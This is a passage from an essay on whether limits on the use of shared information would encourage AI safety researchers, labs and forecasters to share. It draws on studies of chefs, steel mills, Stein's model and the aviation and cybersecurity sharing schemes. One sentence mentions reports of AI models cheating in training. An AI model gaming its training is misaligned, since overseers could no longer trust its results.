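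A chef who had turned someone down may have decided afterwards that the person was untrustworthy. The researchers tried to limit this by not telling chefs that the study was about norms. A larger problem for Leong's claim is that the study shows whom chefs choose to help, not whether they would help fewer people without the rules.

In *Kitchen confidential?* (2013), Di Stefano, King and Verona tested the effect of such rules in an experiment with more than 500 Italian chefs. They found that the rules matter to whether chefs share, but don't fully replace other ways of protecting knowledge. In *Revealing Secret Recipes*, a short account of the work from Bocconi University, the researchers add that the decision also depends on the chef's competitive position and the value of the exchange. A very innovative chef loses a lot if someone copies one of his recipes, whereas two chefs who want to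 promote the same style of cooking both gain from talking.

A related experiment, *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth?*, asked why a chef would help a nearby competitor, who could do him the most damage. Chefs expected neighbours to be more likely to follow the rules, which helped to explain why they were willing to share with them. This is the best support for Leong's claim, because it links sharing to trust about how information will be used, and not only to trust that it will be kept secret. But the chefs were responding to imagined situations, and they may be less willing to share in real ones.

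### Who gets punished

Rules like these work only if someone is willing to punish people who break them. Todesco's *Crime and Punishment in Gourmet Cuisine Kitchens* describes a later study in which the same three researchers interviewed 23 chefs and tested how 534 Italian chefs reacted to hypothetical violations. Chefs could punish an offender by gossiping, withholding knowledge, or refusing to lend ingredients or staff.

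The chefs often let offenders go unpunished. They were 17.2% less likely to punish a colleague with a high reputation, and 18.4% more likely to punish one who worked nearby. They worried most about how other chefs would react, because colleagues might see the punishment itself as the offence. Samin met a similar reaction when he published his complaint about Habryka, who said it felt like retaliation.

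The prospect of having to punish someone can also discourage sharing. Chefs who were more inclined than most to punish a violation were 18.2% less willing to share the knowledge, because saying nothing was easier than helping a colleague they might later have to confront.

If AI researchers behave like chefs, well-known researchers are the most likely to escape punishment. They also hear the most secrets and are the most likely to get funding from investors. A junior evaluator who saw a respected colleague exploit Lab A's information would have good reason to keep quiet.

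Chefs reacted most angrily when someone copied a signature dish, and less when someone copied a technique, which diners rarely notice. Copying a dish is also easy to prove. In March 2006 a chef posted links on an internet forum to photographs of dishes by Robin Wickens, who ran a restaurant in Melbourne, beside near-identical dishes from famous American restaurants, including one where Wickens had worked. Within five days the forum had condemned him and closed the discussion, and he sent letters of apology to two of the American chefs. It would be harder to prove that the evaluator at Lab B left out a training method because she knew it would fail.

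### Steel mills that trained their rivals' workers

Engineers at American steel mills shared a good deal of information without any limit on its use. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 companies with minimills, which make steel from scrap. He chose the four largest companies, six others picked at random, and Quanex, because people in the industry had told him that it behaved differently.

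All of the companies except Quanex traded know-how with other companies, sometimes including direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free, or sent their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Nobody kept an exact tally of these favours, but the engineers expected them to be returned and stopped dealing with companies that had nothing to offer. Quanex thought it had nothing to learn from the others and allowed no visits to its plant.

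Von Hippel explained the pattern with a simple comparison. Suppose that two companies each have one secret. Let *R* be what a secret earns a company when both have it, and let Δ*R* be the extra profit from keeping it exclusive. A company that trades ends up with two shared secrets, worth 2*R*. If neither trades, each keeps one exclusive secret, worth *R* + Δ*R*. Trading therefore pays both of them over time if

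*R* > Δ*R*

Most of the know-how met this condition. It saved time or reduced waste, but a competent engineer could have worked it out without help. Companies shared less when a secret was worth more. Aerospace engineers said they normally shared freely, stopped when a large government contract was coming up, and started again after somebody had won it.

The steel engineers traded information expecting each other to use it. They were willing to do this because the stakes were small and they might get a favour in return. Their behaviour is evidence against the idea that people need a limit on use before they will share.

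AI researchers could probably trade debugging tips as ordinary favours. Lab A would have no reason to trade knowledge of its failed method that way, because the knowledge is worth much more to it while others don't have it. But it might still show the method to someone who had promised not to use it elsewhere. If limits on use lead to more sharing, they should make the most difference for secrets like this one, which people would otherwise keep to themselves.

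### When honest conversation stops paying

In 2008, the economist Jeremy Stein built a model of why competitors might tell each other the truth. Two people take turns offering ideas, and each new idea builds on the one before. If one person holds back, the other can't produce the next idea, so the person who held back never gets to hear it. Stein shows that without this link between ideas, both would do better by misleading each other, and honest conversation would never start.

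Three numbers decide whether the conversation continues:

- *p* is the chance that the other person can come up with a useful reply.
- *β* is the value of each new idea as a share of the value of the one before it.
- *θ* is the share of customers for whom the two compete.

If the latest idea is worth 1, the next reply is worth *p* × *β* on average. Giving the idea away costs the speaker his advantage over the other person, but only among the customers they both want. Once Stein has counted all the possible later replies as well, both people do best to keep talking honestly as long as

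*p* × *β* ≥ *θ*

If the chance of a useful reply is one half and each idea is worth 90% as much as the last, the left side is 0.45. Two companies would keep talking if they competed for 30% of their customers, but not if they competed for 60%.

The model gives Leong some support. A forecaster who sells nothing does not compete with the laboratories, so *θ* is close to zero and a source loses almost nothing by talking to him. If he might start an AI company next year, *θ* rises and the source has a reason to hold back now. A believable promise not to use her information in a product would lower *θ* again.

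But a founder can also end the exchange himself. In Stein's model, a person who ends the conversation gains only a lead of one idea. A forecaster who founds a company on what he has heard may gain far more, and he may no longer need the next reply. Suppose all his future conversations are worth $200,000 to him, and a company built on one secret would earn him $5 million. Even if every source found out and refused to speak to him again, he would come out $4.8 million ahead. A community that can only withhold future conversations cannot deter him. The threat is weaker still if sources are unlikely to notice.

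Stein also found that rough impressions can spread through a whole field, while the best and most developed ideas stay with the few people who produced them. After a long and productive conversation, a person who approaches somebody new has to give away everything the first two worked out, in return for perhaps one further idea. In one of Stein's examples, people start a new conversation if they have built up six ideas, but not if they have seven. Forecasters who rely on informal talk should therefore expect to hear much more about which methods look promising than about how to make them work.

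### Data that people may use only for safety

Some industries have written limits on use into law or formal agreements so that companies will report their own mistakes. American aviation has the closest equivalent to a safety collaboration. In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). Airlines contribute flight recorder data and their crews' voluntary reports. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, holds the data, and a board of government and industry representatives decides which studies to run.

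Members of ASIAS may use its data only to improve safety. An airline can compare itself with the industry, but it can't look up how a named competitor performed. FAA regulations stop the agency from punishing an airline or its crews on the basis of flight data from an approved programme, except for criminal or deliberate acts. ASIAS began with a few airlines and grew to more than 40.

An earlier reporting scheme is better evidence that the limits themselves matter. In 1975 the FAA asked pilots to report their own errors and near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the next year NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports and removed the names. The scheme now receives very many reports each year. Other things changed over those decades, but the FAA itself thought pilots would say more to someone who could not use their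 reports against them.

A 2005 federal law gives hospitals a similar arrangement. They can send accounts of medical errors to a patient safety organisation, which studies the accounts and advises hospitals on how to avoid repeating the errors. The law makes this material confidential and keeps it out of most lawsuits, and the Department of Health and Human Services can fine anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it. However, the rules mainly cover disclosure and largely let each organisation decide how to use the material internally. A patient safety organisation that belongs to a larger company must keep the material separate from the rest of the business, an information barrier like METR's.

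The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims for sharing signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server. The government may use what it receives only for listed purposes, mainly cybersecurity and fighting certain serious crimes, and may not use it to regulate the lawful activities of the company that sent it. A company that receives information must respect any lawful limit the sender has put on its use.

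| Scheme | Main limit on use | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| ASIAS | Safety studies only; no punishment by the FAA except for criminal or deliberate acts | The joint board and MITRE; the FAA's own regulations |
| Patient safety organisations | No use as evidence in most lawsuits; few limits on internal use | Judges; the health department, which can fine people for disclosure |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Listed purposes for the government; the sender's conditions for companies | Inspectors general review the agencies; companies largely have to protect themselves |

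Legal protection has not been enough to keep companies sharing under the cybersecurity law. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, after a major contributor stopped taking part. Companies also can't count on the law staying in force. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for less than three months, then extended it to 30 September 2026. Before sharing, a company now has to check whether Congress has renewed the law beyond that date, although information shared while it was in force stays protected.

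All three schemes mostly address fear of punishment, lawsuits or embarrassment. Airlines compete on fares and routes, so in Stein's terms they hardly compete over the information they share. An airline that learns how to avoid a dangerous airport approach takes no passengers from the airline that reported it. AI companies do compete over shared information, because a report on how a model cheats in training may also help a competitor train a better model. An AI scheme could copy ASIAS's rule against punishment fairly easily, but it would need much stronger protection against commercial use.

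### Attempts in AI

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is one of the few detailed attempts to write such rules for AI safety. Conjecture, an AI alignment company, wanted to stop its research from speeding up AI development elsewhere. It labelled each project secret, private or public. For a secret project, staff had to keep a list of everyone who knew about it, and anyone who leaked on purpose would lose their job.

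The policy includes a calculation that shows why the lists had to be short. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74%. If each has a 95% chance, the group's chance falls to 21%. The calculation assumes that people's slips are independent of one another.

Conjecture published the policy partly because it hoped that organisations with similar rules could speak to each other more freely, a version of Leong's claim, but it offered no evidence that they would. It acknowledged that trust between organisations rested mostly on the threat that a leaker's reputation would be "forever tarnished", and thought this was enough because alignment was a small field. Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter, so its current rules may differ from the 2022 text.

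The policy is also mainly about disclosure. It forbids staff to spread a secret technique for training models faster, but the published rules don't address an employee who resigns and uses the technique alone. The rule proposed in the forum post *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* has the same gap. A researcher who hears an idea from someone who considers it dangerous must not repeat it, even if she thinks the danger is imaginary. She may discuss it if she already knew it or later discovers it herself. The author hoped this would make researchers "mostly" safe to confide in, but concedes in a footnote that a listener could still use the idea to speed up her own AI research, or could drift towards it half-consciously and then believe she had found it independently.

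One commenter suggested that a listener who would have had the same idea within a week should have to keep quiet only for that week. The English court that barred Bakkavor from using a rival's recipes for about nine months reasoned in much the same way. A court can hear evidence about how long a discovery would have taken, but a researcher would have to guess and would have an incentive to underestimate.

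The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. The text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what would happen to a member that used the shared information to improve its products. The agreement is between companies and gives evaluators and forecasters no rights.

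The members are few and deal with each other constantly, but they compete for many of the same customers. The evidence from chefs, steel and Stein all suggests that they will share warnings about attackers, since this does them little harm, and say much less about how they train their models. Von Hippel thought that chemical companies might gain in the same way from telling their competitors about the hazards of dioxin. Sharing such warnings is useful for safety but probably doesn't need a new norm.

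### Whether AI safety is still small enough

Conjecture's reliance on reputation made more sense in 2022 than now, because more companies and governments want outside evaluations and many evaluators will never have met. The groups with the deepest access are still small, though. METR has six staff at Anthropic, and if one of them exploited what she saw, her colleagues and most other evaluators would probably hear about it.

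METR also has a strong reason to prevent that, because it needs the labs to invite it back. METR and Anthropic are like two chefs who expect to ask each other for help for years. Forecasters depend on their sources in the same way, but only while they remain forecasters. Tamay Besiroglu was able to join Google DeepMind despite the harsh reaction to Mechanize's launch, and he can learn about AI from his colleagues there. Nobody has shown that he misused anything. But if he had, the chefs' main punishment, refusing to share again, would have harmed him very little.

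His investors and his new employer had no obvious reason to care what safety researchers thought. Fauchart and von Hippel point out that such norms bind only people who want the group's approval. Mass-market clothing companies, for example, copy fashion designers freely because they don't belong to the designers' circle. The AI industry is much larger and richer than the safety field, and it offers jobs to people who have lost the safety field's approval.

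Breaches are also much harder to see in safety research than in a restaurant, especially when someone uses a secret without telling anyone. Safety researchers can therefore enforce a duty of non-disclosure more easily than the duty of non-use that Leong wants.

The chefs also had the advantage of agreeing on the rules. All ten interviewed in France knew, without being told, that exact copying was wrong. AI researchers don't have a shared set of rules, as the disputes over Mechanize and Samin's request showed. A source can't rely on an unwritten rule if she doesn't know whether her listener accepts it. A forecasting group could solve that problem by having its staff make a written promise.

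A group that did this could also test whether Leong is right. Before a round of interviews, it could tell a random half of its sources that its staff have promised to use what they hear only for the forecast. The other half would hear only the usual assurance of confidentiality. If the first half answered more of the sensitive questions, the promise would be worth the restriction it places on the staff. The group would need a fairly large number of sources to detect a modest difference, so several groups might have to run the test together.
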